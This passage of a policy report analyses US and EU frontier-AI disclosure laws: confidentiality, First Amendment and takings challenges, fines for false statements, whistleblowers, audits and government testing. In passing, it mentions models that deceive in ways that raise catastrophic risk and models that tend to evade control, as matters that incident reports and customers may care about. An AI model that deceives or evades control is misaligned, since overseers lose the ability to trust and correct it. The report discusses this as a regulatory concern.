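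Journalists and others can still ask EU institutions for documents under a separate regulation. The institutions must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This public-interest test resembles Hattingh's first remedy, but applies to reports instead of published frameworks. California's exemption for incident reports and summaries has no such test.

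### How secrets can still get out

Legal confidentiality doesn't protect companies' filings from hackers. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' earnings before publication. The commission later accused a group of traders of making more than $4 million from the stolen information. In January 2024, hackers got into a Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency system that held chemical plants' security plans. The agency found no evidence of copying but warned companies that the hackers might have had access to the plans. The agency's main job is protecting others from such attacks, so an ordinary state office shouldn't assume that it can do better.

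The best protection is to collect only what officials will use. None of the disclosure duties in these laws makes a company hand over its model weights, so a thief who broke into an agency would not get the most valuable secret. Officials could read some other details at the company instead of collecting copies, as Illinois auditors may have to. But this would make it harder to compare companies or return to a document months later, and the company would know exactly what officials had read.

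Sharing a document adds risk because every copy needs protecting. Suppose each organization that holds it has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, independent of the others. If four agencies have copies as well as the company, the chance that at least one of the five suffers a breach rises from 2% to about 9.6%. The added risk may be worth accepting for a warning about a biological threat that a health agency needs to see, but it is harder to justify for a routine summary that three of the agencies don't need.

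A report can also become subject to different public-records rules when it is shared with another state. New York's act exempts reports that the office shares with other government bodies, but only under New York's own records law. New York officials could reduce the risk of disclosure by sending a two-paragraph warning instead of the full report, or by first requiring a written promise of confidentiality.

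Officials can also leak. Criminal penalties deter some federal employees, but SB 53 sets no penalty for a state official who reveals a company's summary. Other California laws may apply. An agency that logs who opens each document can narrow down the source of a leak. It can't prevent all leaks, and some would serve the public, for example by revealing that officials had ignored a serious warning.

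Agency staff who leave for a developer's competitor are a harder problem, because agencies and developers want the same experts. A former official may not need to take any documents, because some of the most valuable secrets fit in a single sentence, such as the news that a rival spent six months on a method and abandoned it. EU officials have a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave, but it's hard to prove that someone used what they remember. None of the three state acts makes officials who have read the filings wait before joining a developer, though general ethics rules may impose some limits. A long waiting period would discourage the experts whom the agencies most need. Keeping business plans out of the reports would protect companies with less harm to recruitment.

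### How secrecy protects the regulator

Confidentiality also makes it hard for the public to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a passengers' group asked for documents that Boeing had submitted while seeking approval to return the plane to service. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration had promised transparency, but an appeals court held in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) that such broad promises did not end Boeing's expectation of confidentiality. Passengers therefore couldn't examine the evidence behind the agency's decision that the plane was safe.

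California's annual report on AI incidents must be anonymized and leave out trade secrets. Because there are so few frontier developers, even an anonymous description may identify a company, so officials might remove most of the useful detail. The public may then be unable to tell an uneventful year from one in which officials ignored several warnings.

An agency could report on its own work without exposing anyone's secrets, for example by publishing how many summaries it received and read, how often it asked for more information, and how many cases it referred to the attorney general. It could also release old reports after a few years, once the commercial details have lost their value, while still withholding anything that would help an attacker. Both steps would make it harder for an agency to neglect its job unnoticed, with little burden on developers.

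### What each channel can carry

The commercial cost of disclosure depends heavily on what kind of information a company discloses, so the broad claim that safety transparency exposes trade secrets is not very informative.

| Information | Publish? | Report confidentially? |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds, promised safeguards and main test results | Yes; leading developers already publish much of this | Only if the published version has redactions |
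| How the company ran a test | Enough for an expert to judge it | Yes, including methods a rival could copy |
| Abilities and uses of unreleased models | A general description, with more after release | Yes |
| Weaknesses in security or monitoring | Only after the company fixes them | Yes, but without instructions for exploiting them |
| Dangerous answers from weapons tests | No, only the conclusion | Only to specialists who need them |
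| Model weights and source code | No | Not routinely; officials can arrange tests at the company |

The first row is the easiest to defend. Companies published frameworks and system cards before any law required it, which is good evidence that they could tolerate roughly that level of disclosure. Some probably left out the most sensitive parts, so it is weaker evidence that they could tolerate publishing more detail.

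Information about an unreleased model loses much of its commercial value once customers can use the model. This weakens the case for confidentiality, so a law could require companies to publish more at release.

Test methods are the hardest details to classify as public or confidential. Outside experts need them to judge a company's claims, but rivals could save money by copying them, and published questions may leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test. Companies could publish the design of a test and a few harmless sample questions, and give officials the full set. A developer would sometimes lose part of its lead in testing. That seems acceptable when the company cites the test as its evidence that a model is safe to release.

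## Constitutional limits in the United States

The US Constitution limits what a disclosure law can require. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people and companies speak. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use, and trade secrets can count as property. The AI company xAI cites both provisions in its lawsuit against a California law on training data. An appeals court heard the case in November 2026, and its ruling could also affect safety laws such as SB 53.

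### Why a duty to publish counts as speech

Freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent. In 1977, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not punish drivers for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their license plates. A company required to post a safety framework on its website is also made to say something it might have preferred to keep private, so courts can review the requirement as compelled speech.

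Most compelled disclosure is still legal. Companies label food, report accidents and file tax returns, and judges rarely object. The outcome of a challenge depends heavily on how closely the court examines the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
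| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates what someone says, and the speech isn't commercial | It has a compelling reason, and the law is narrowly tailored to it | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | Its interest is substantial, the law directly advances it, and the law goes no further than necessary | Could go either way |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

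*Central Hudson* (1980) and *Zauderer* (1985) were Supreme Court cases about advertising by an electric utility and a lawyer, respectively. Commercial speech includes advertisements and other offers to do business, but courts disagree about how much else it covers.

Courts usually applied *Zauderer* to factual disclosures by businesses until a 2018 Supreme Court decision about notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since rejected cancer warnings about the chemicals glyphosate and acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a state would be unwise to rely on *Zauderer* when defending a law about that risk.

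### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train them, and it reaches back to systems released since 2022. The summary must cover twelve topics, including:

- who owns the datasets or where they came from
- roughly how much data they contain
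- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the developer cleaned or changed them, and why
- when the data was collected
- whether the developer used synthetic data

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a short summary the next day that it said gave away no trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company claimed that full compliance would destroy its trade secrets without compensation, that the law compelled it to speak, and that the wording was too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the lawsuit continued.

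On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, the California law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public, so strict scrutiny would apply unless the summaries were commercial speech. Bernal thought they probably were, because they help people choose between models. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether a model's training included medical data.

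xAI argued that California really wanted to influence the opinions its models express, by exposing data that people might consider biased. Bernal found no sign of this in the statute. The language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labor federation that supported the bill.

Of the two easier tests, he chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising, though he was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he left open whether they would help consumers much and whether the law required more than necessary. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, which was less than the likelihood it needed for an injunction.

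xAI's other claims failed mainly because they were too general. It said that datasets could be trade secrets, but did not identify anything unusual about its own. It objected that the law did not define "dataset", but used the word throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. A company that gave the court specific evidence of what it would lose might do better.

On appeal, xAI argued that California's only asserted interest was satisfying "consumer curiosity", which Bernal had acknowledged is generally not enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that giving the public this information is an important government interest. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting relaxed review for laws that provide accurate information about commercial products.

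The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

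California could win this appeal in a way that makes other laws harder to defend. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* notes that even intermediate review under the *Central Hudson* test would give companies a stronger basis to sue and could delay legislation. A broad free speech ruling for xAI would be much worse for the states, because it could threaten the publication duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to laws other than AB 2013.

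### Facts and judgments in SB 53

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie disclosures to a product and how the company makes or uses it, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's position on a contested issue.

Nine days before the xAI hearing, a divided Ninth Circuit panel made a similar distinction in a challenge to two California climate laws. According to the National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but held that two other requirements were likely unconstitutional. One would make companies report emissions by independent suppliers and customers. The other, in a law called SB 261, would make them publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The court considered the SB 261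 report noncommercial speech because it required subjective predictions about a politically contested issue.

SB 53 requires publication of both facts and predictions, so a court could uphold some of its duties and reject others.

| What SB 53 makes companies publish | Fact or judgment? | How easy to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and intended uses | Facts about a product | Easy |
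| Safety test results and the role of outside evaluators | Mostly facts | Fairly easy |
| How the company tests models and protects them | Facts about its own practices, on topics the state chose | Fairly easy |
| Why it changed its framework | Its explanation of a business decision | Uncertain |
| Summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments | Partly predictions | Hardest |

The duty to explain changes has a precedent in drug pricing law. Oregon requires drug companies to report why they raised a price, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that requirement in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), holding that it compelled commercial speech and survived intermediate scrutiny. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that an explanation of pricing strategy was noncommercial speech. He accepted requiring companies to report plain facts such as the drug's price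 and sales revenue.

The risk summaries are much closer to SB 261. A developer has to say whether its model might contribute to a catastrophe, as California defines it, which is a prediction about a disputed subject. Perault's argument that compelled risk predictions violate the First Amendment therefore looks stronger after the climate decision.

California could answer that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reach a particular conclusion, since a developer may report that it considers the risk negligible. This probably won't be enough by itself, because the court in the climate case objected to making companies form and publish such judgments at all. California would do better to argue that the summaries describe a product. A bank deciding whether to let a model run its software has an obvious commercial reason to ask whether the model tends to evade control. That argument is weaker for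 the risk of biological weapons, since most potential victims would never be customers.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would have an unusually strong interest, because preventing mass deaths matters more than satisfying curiosity about training data. The state would still have to show that publication helps prevent them. In the climate case, the court found no evidence that making companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions reduces emissions, and it suggested that the state could inform the public about climate risks less restrictively by encouraging voluntary disclosure. California's legislature has found that voluntary AI disclosures were inconsistent and insufficient, which answers part of this objection. Evidence that mandatory publication makes catastrophes less likely would be harder to find for a law less than a year old.

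Legislators could reduce the danger by asking for the facts behind a risk assessment. A company would publish its model's score on each dangerous-capability test in its framework, the score that would have triggered extra safeguards, and which safeguards it applied. Readers could then interpret the scores themselves. Many would struggle to do so without the company's analysis, but companies would have good reason to provide it voluntarily, especially if the scores looked alarming.

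### Does reporting only to the government avoid the problem?

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 show that keeping reports confidential doesn't always protect a reporting law from a First Amendment challenge, even though a duty to file seems less like compelled speech when the company isn't addressing the public.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned AB 587, a California law that required social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The attorney general had to publish the reports. The Eastern District of California refused to block the law in 2023, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed and applied strict scrutiny to the reporting requirement. It suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies, but AB 587 went further by making them address politically divisive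 subjects in categories the state had chosen.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. Businesses had to give these assessments to the attorney general on request, but the act kept them out of public records. California argued that requiring a confidential report to the government could not unconstitutionally compel speech. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, because the requirement made businesses give opinions about what content was harmful and then act on them.

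| Law | Who receives the information | What companies have to say | Ninth Circuit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 587, social media | Attorney general, then the public | How they handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content | Likely unconstitutional |
| Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Attorney general only, on request | Whether content might harm children, and how they will reduce the risk | Likely unconstitutional |
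| Oregon drug-pricing law | State agency, then the public, except for most trade secrets | Prices, costs, profits and reasons for price increases | Constitutional |
| SB 253, a company's own emissions | State agency, then the public | Measured or estimated emissions | May proceed |
| SB 261, climate risk | The public | Predictions about climate-related financial risk | Likely unconstitutional |

In these cases, the content of the report mattered more than who received it. Courts blocked the requirements to submit confidential assessments but allowed the requirements to report drug prices and emissions figures, even though the public would see them.

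The *Stolfi* decision is more favorable to requirements to report to the government than this pattern suggests. The majority saw "several compelling reasons" not to presume that strict scrutiny applies whenever a company must file a report, and to reserve it for reports that make a company express a political or ideological message. Other appeals courts have taken this approach. One upheld a tax form that required a lawyer to identify clients who paid in cash, and another upheld a rule requiring investment managers to report their holdings to federal regulators every quarter. The majority quoted an opinion describing "thousands" of routine reporting rules, including those for accidents and environmental spills.

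Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* says *Stolfi* established that only political or ideological reports get strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit. That seems to overstate the decision. The court didn't need such a rule to uphold Oregon's law, because it found that the reports were commercial speech and that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. *NetChoice* also remains a precedent, and companies will cite it.

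SB 53's incident reports should be fairly safe from constitutional challenge under either approach. They include a date and a short description of what happened, much like the accident reports that governments have long required. The company has to use some judgment in deciding whether a model's deception materially increased catastrophic risk, but the report is mostly factual.

The internal-use summaries are more vulnerable. They contain predictions, as SB 261's reports did, and they concern models that people outside the company may be unable to buy, so a state would have difficulty arguing that they are commercial speech. The court in *NetChoice* ruled against a requirement for similar assessments even though they were confidential. But those assessments covered lawful content that businesses showed to children, which raised fears that the state was using the businesses to censor speech.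 The SB 53 summaries instead cover the dangers of the developers' own technology.

California could also argue that these summaries would survive strict scrutiny. Only the largest developers file them, the law requires only summaries of assessments they have already made, and officials have few other ways to learn about a model that stays in-house. Keeping the summaries confidential would help this argument because it limits the burden on the company to what the state needs.

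The same reasoning could count against requiring publication. If a confidential report would protect the public just as well, a company can argue that forcing it to speak publicly is more extensive than necessary. States should therefore be able to explain what publication adds, such as letting independent experts check a company's reasoning or letting employees expose a broken promise.

States can also collect the facts and publish them on a government website. In a 1988 case about charity fundraisers, the Supreme Court suggested that North Carolina could publish the financial forms it already collected instead of making fundraisers recite the figures to donors. This approach would work for test results and release dates. It wouldn't make a requirement to give opinions on contested subjects constitutional, since AB 587 failed even though it also sent reports through the attorney general.

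### When publication takes property

The Takings Clause is a bigger obstacle to transparency requirements than to reporting requirements. If a law makes a company publish a trade secret, anyone can use the information, and no later court order can make it secret again. Filing the same information confidentially usually preserves its commercial value.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get approval for its pesticides, and the agency could use that data when considering competitors' applications. Whether this was a taking depended largely on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed the data over:

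| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Warned companies that the agency could use and disclose some data | No |

An early promise of secrecy can therefore bind later lawmakers, but only for information that companies provided or developed while relying on it. In 1978, Congress could change the rules for new applications, but it could not break the earlier promise without compensating those companies.

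California's exemption for internal-use summaries could create a similar expectation. If the legislature decided in 2030 to publish everything companies had filed since 2026, developers could argue that they had included valuable secrets because the law kept the summaries confidential. Lawmakers who might want to release old reports should say so before companies file them. For example, the law could make each summary public after five years unless its release would still endanger anyone.

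Oregon's drug law shows how warning companies that their trade secrets may be disclosed can help a law withstand a takings challenge. The state agency must keep trade secrets off its website unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, and the agency had published none of the claimed information. The industry still sued over the exception. All three judges in *Stolfi* rejected its argument that any use of the exception would be a taking. The judge who dissented on free speech agreed because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy. The exception survived, though a particular disclosure could still lead to a claim for compensation.

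A Massachusetts law required cigarette makers to give the state the ingredients of each brand, which the state could publish for health reasons. The First Circuit struck the law down in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes the case as the only one in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

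The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication would destroy the secret's entire value, and a regulation that does that is automatically a taking. The other applied the usual balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), which considers the economic loss, whether the owner reasonably expected to keep the property, and the nature of the government's action. Their disagreement makes it hard to predict how another court would treat an AI law.

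xAI made both arguments against AB 2013. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that either will succeed, mainly because a high-level summary needn't reveal a valuable method. A company can say that it filters its training data without saying how. It would also be hard to show that AI companies reasonably expected no such regulation when the technology was so new. xAI has a better argument about systems released before the law passed, since it can't avoid the duty by withdrawing from a market it entered in 2022 or 2023.

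SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safer from takings challenges than AB 2013 because they address a more urgent public interest and let companies redact trade secrets, which AB 2013 does not. Redaction makes the laws much harder to challenge as takings, but it can also make the published frameworks uninformative. If legislators later narrow the redaction rules, they could apply the change only to models released afterward, so that companies know the terms before they release a model.

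Confidential filing can still lead to a taking if officials misuse what they receive. If an official read about one developer's secret testing method and told its competitors to adopt it, the developer would have a complaint much like Monsanto's. The state might have to pay for the method even though the public might benefit from safer models.

Musser recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation without challenging the whole law. The First Circuit struck down the Massachusetts statute partly because it offered no compensation, while the Supreme Court in *Monsanto* accepted a system that required companies to seek compensation through arbitration first. An AI law could include a similar process for the rare case in which the public needs information that is a genuine trade secret. The state might then owe a developer several million dollars for publishing a test method, but its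 other disclosure rules would remain in force.

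## Checking whether disclosures and reports are true

A disclosure law that courts uphold can still lead to false disclosures. Transparency and reporting requirements both rely on developers to describe their own models, and often only a company's staff know whether the description is accurate. Lawmakers can ban false statements, fine companies that make them, protect employees who expose them, require outside audits, or let officials test the models. Bans, fines and whistleblower protections work best on published statements, because many people can compare those with what they know. Confidential reports have few readers, so checking them depends more on audits and official testing.

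### What counts as a false statement

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework. The text AGORA reproduces doesn't limit the ban to official documents, so the ban seems to cover a blog post or an interview with the chief executive as well as a confidential summary.

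The ban excludes statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception while amending the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Some exception makes sense, because tests for dangerous abilities are immature and an honest company will sometimes be wrong. A company has to meet both conditions, so an unreasonable statement isn't protected even if the company believed it. But the attorney general will usually need emails or test logs to show what the company knew.

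A ban on false statements is much easier to enforce against false factual claims than against dubious opinions. If a company writes that its model correctly answered 40% of a set of questions about pathogens, and its logs show 75%, the statement is false. If it writes that its safeguards are "adequate", the state has to argue about what that word means. The ban therefore achieves more when the law also requires specific figures.

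A company that lies in public also faces more potential opponents than one that lies in a confidential summary. Outsiders can test a released model against its system card, and customers or investors who relied on the card may try to sue under other laws. The New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private lawsuits under the acts themselves. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that California's law has no such express bar, though only the attorney general can seek its fines. Another firm, Akerman, considers it an open question whether private plaintiffs could cite a violation of the Illinois act to support a consumer protection claim. Plaintiffs are unlikely to see a false confidential summary, so they couldn't cite it in a lawsuit.

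### What companies risk by lying

| | What the law bans | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York | False or misleading statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
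| Illinois | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
| European Union | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The New York entry comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the Illinois entry from Akerman. Legislators cut the maximum fine in California's bill from $10 million to $1 million. In both California and Illinois, the fine depends on how severe the violation is, so a company would rarely face the maximum.

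A simple calculation shows how much these differences could matter. A company that cares only about money gains by concealing a fact if

*chance of detection × fine < cost of telling.*

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that someone exposes a false statement. With SB 53's $1 million maximum, the expected fine is $300,000, or 0.06% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $300 million, so the expected fine is $90 million, or 0.9% of revenue.

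Suppose the larger company has found a serious weakness in its safeguards. Publishing this would cost it $20 million by driving away customers and helping rivals. Reporting it confidentially would cost only $2 million, mostly for lawyers and answering officials' questions. But fewer people would read a confidential report, so the chance of catching a false one is 10%, compared with 30% for a published one.

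| | Published statement | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of telling the truth | $20 million | $2 million |
| Chance of detecting a lie | 30% | 10% |
| Expected fine with a $1 million maximum | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected fine with a $300 million maximum | $90 million | $30 million |
| Fine needed to make honesty cheaper | About $67 million | $20 million |

The company would lie in both cases under SB 53 and tell the truth in both under the European maximum. The last row shows the fine needed to deter lying, which is the cost of telling the truth divided by the chance of detecting a lie. Confidentiality lowers this fine because it cuts the cost by a factor of ten and the chance of detection by only a factor of three. If officials had only a 1% chance of catching a false confidential report, the necessary fine would rise to $200 million, and confidentiality would make lying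 more attractive.

A company caught lying also risks its reputation. If exposure would cost it $80 million in lost business on top of SB 53's fine, the expected cost of lying in public rises to about $24 million, almost all of it from lost business, and honesty becomes cheaper than lying. The attorney general has to seek the fine in a civil lawsuit, and publicity from the suit may hurt the company more than the fine, even if the lie was in a confidential report.

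### Employees who know the truth

Most evidence of a false statement is inside the company, so employees are often the first people who could expose it. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

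A developer may not retaliate against employees who report concerns or use a contract to keep them quiet. If it does, they can sue. The employee has to show that reporting probably contributed to the punishment, and the developer must then present clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

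Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and show the reports to its directors and officers every quarter, except those a report accuses. This could stop a safety team's concerns from going no further than a middle manager.

The special protection has important gaps. Legislators removed contractors from it, although outside testers may know better than anyone whether a company has described their results accurately. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects them when they report lawbreaking but may not help if they report a danger that doesn't break the law. The special protection also doesn't cover reports to journalists.

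Illinois took a broader approach to employees by amending its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith reports of violations of the new act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In the EU, a general whistleblower directive covers people who report violations of the AI Act, including contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

Whistleblowing works better when a company has published its claims, because any employee can read a system card and notice if it is wrong. When the company instead sends the state a confidential summary, an engineer who knows that a safeguard failed can't tell whether the company lied about it without seeing the summary. A law could largely fix this by requiring the company to show each summary to the people who did the assessments before filing it. That would add little work and should reveal little that they don't already know.

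### The objection that nobody checks routinely

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but says it provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, so the state may pursue only fairly egregious cases. It gave this as a reason not to model a federal law on SB 53.

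The description of SB 53 is accurate. California's attorney general has general power to subpoena records in an investigation, but the office needs a reason to open one, and a company that lies carefully in a confidential summary may never give it one.

The group's second objection is that SB 53 sets no standard for the commitments companies make. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't consider them important. An auditor could confirm that this statement was true without making the public any safer.

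### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent checks on frontier developers. Its bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the laws of California, New York and the EU rely instead on developers' own documents and accounts of their compliance. This slightly understates EU oversight, because the Commission can now demand documents and test models.

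The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, subject to the act's rules on competence, financial ties and fees.

The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. In a report that the lead auditor certifies and signs, the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, point out any material deviations and recommend changes. Once the developer has the report, it has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy for the public and to send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

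Audits should help most with confidential information, because an auditor can compare a company's claims with records that no other outsider sees. It is less clear how far audits will cover the confidential summaries of internal-use risks, because Akerman says the audit covers compliance with the act, while Wilson Sonsini says it covers the act's framework requirements.

Industry groups object that the law depends on an auditing profession that does not yet exist. The Computer and Communications Industry Association says Illinois lacks the necessary infrastructure, standards and qualified evaluators, and urged the state to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut are doing. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, says companies would have to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House,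 points to a growing field of auditors that includes large international accounting firms.

The lack of standards is a serious objection to auditing AI companies. Accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether a company's revenue figures are right, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was thorough. Many of an auditor's questions will be simpler, though, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, reported the results correctly, and applied the safeguards that its own thresholds required. An auditor with access to the records can answer these questions now, and they matter most for catching a lie.

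The choice of auditor is a harder problem. Akerman estimates that the law covers perhaps a dozen companies, so an auditor known for harsh reports could quickly run out of clients, even if none of its fees depended on its findings.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In an experiment, the researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Judgments about AI safety are harder to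 repeat than pollution readings, but Illinois could adopt random assignment and central payment for a dozen companies without much difficulty.

Audits also don't make up for small fines. If audits raised the chance of catching a false confidential report from 10% to 60% in the earlier example, the expected fine for a first violation in Illinois would be $600,000, still much less than the $2 million cost of telling the truth. A published audit report that criticizes the company could be a much greater deterrent, if the company can't redact the criticism.

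### California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, but the payment terms must not depend on the result, and the company must not control them.

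The second law covers anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a public state register may sell or conduct these audits from January 1, 2029. Auditors may not check their own work or seek a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An auditing firm also can't assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have banned auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but the final text lets them join as soon as it ends. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's standards instead.

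Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and SB 813 states this expressly. Early versions of that bill gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for an audit, because certification would have protected them in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. One version made certification a defense to liability, and a later one created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final version of SB 813, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is only relevant evidence. Legislators were probably right to drop the defense, since people harmed by a model could have lost their cases because an auditor was lenient. But a developer with something to hide now has little reason to hire an auditor.

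Anthropic proposed a stricter system in June 2026, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are checks compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, starting within six months of enactment |
| Who chooses the outsider? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer |
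| What can the outsider see? | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Unredacted risk reports and system cards, the most capable models, and answers to relevant questions |
| What does the public get? | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's registration details and methods, but not its findings | The evaluator's own review, including its opinion of any redactions |

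AB 1405 requires the auditor to list any material gaps in the access or evidence it received. This rule is useful because a company could otherwise get a favorable audit by limiting what the auditor sees. But the auditor gives its report to the company, which doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state. The public could therefore know how an auditor works without learning what it found.

These laws will be more useful if California later requires audits, since it would already have a register and rules on independence. They might also help Illinois. Its audits begin a year before California has to open its register, but SB 813's criteria are due around when those audits start, and Illinois officials could use them to judge whether an auditor is competent. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

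### Testing by governments

Officials who test a model themselves don't have to trust the developer or its auditor. The European Commission has the power to do this and can fine a company that refuses access. California officials have no such power, and the US federal testing scheme is voluntary.

Government testing is most useful for claims that outsiders can't check, such as those about unreleased models, models without their safeguards, or the most dangerous biology tests. If the company cooperates, officials can check these claims and publish a short conclusion, for example that they could not reproduce the company's result, without revealing how they ran the test.

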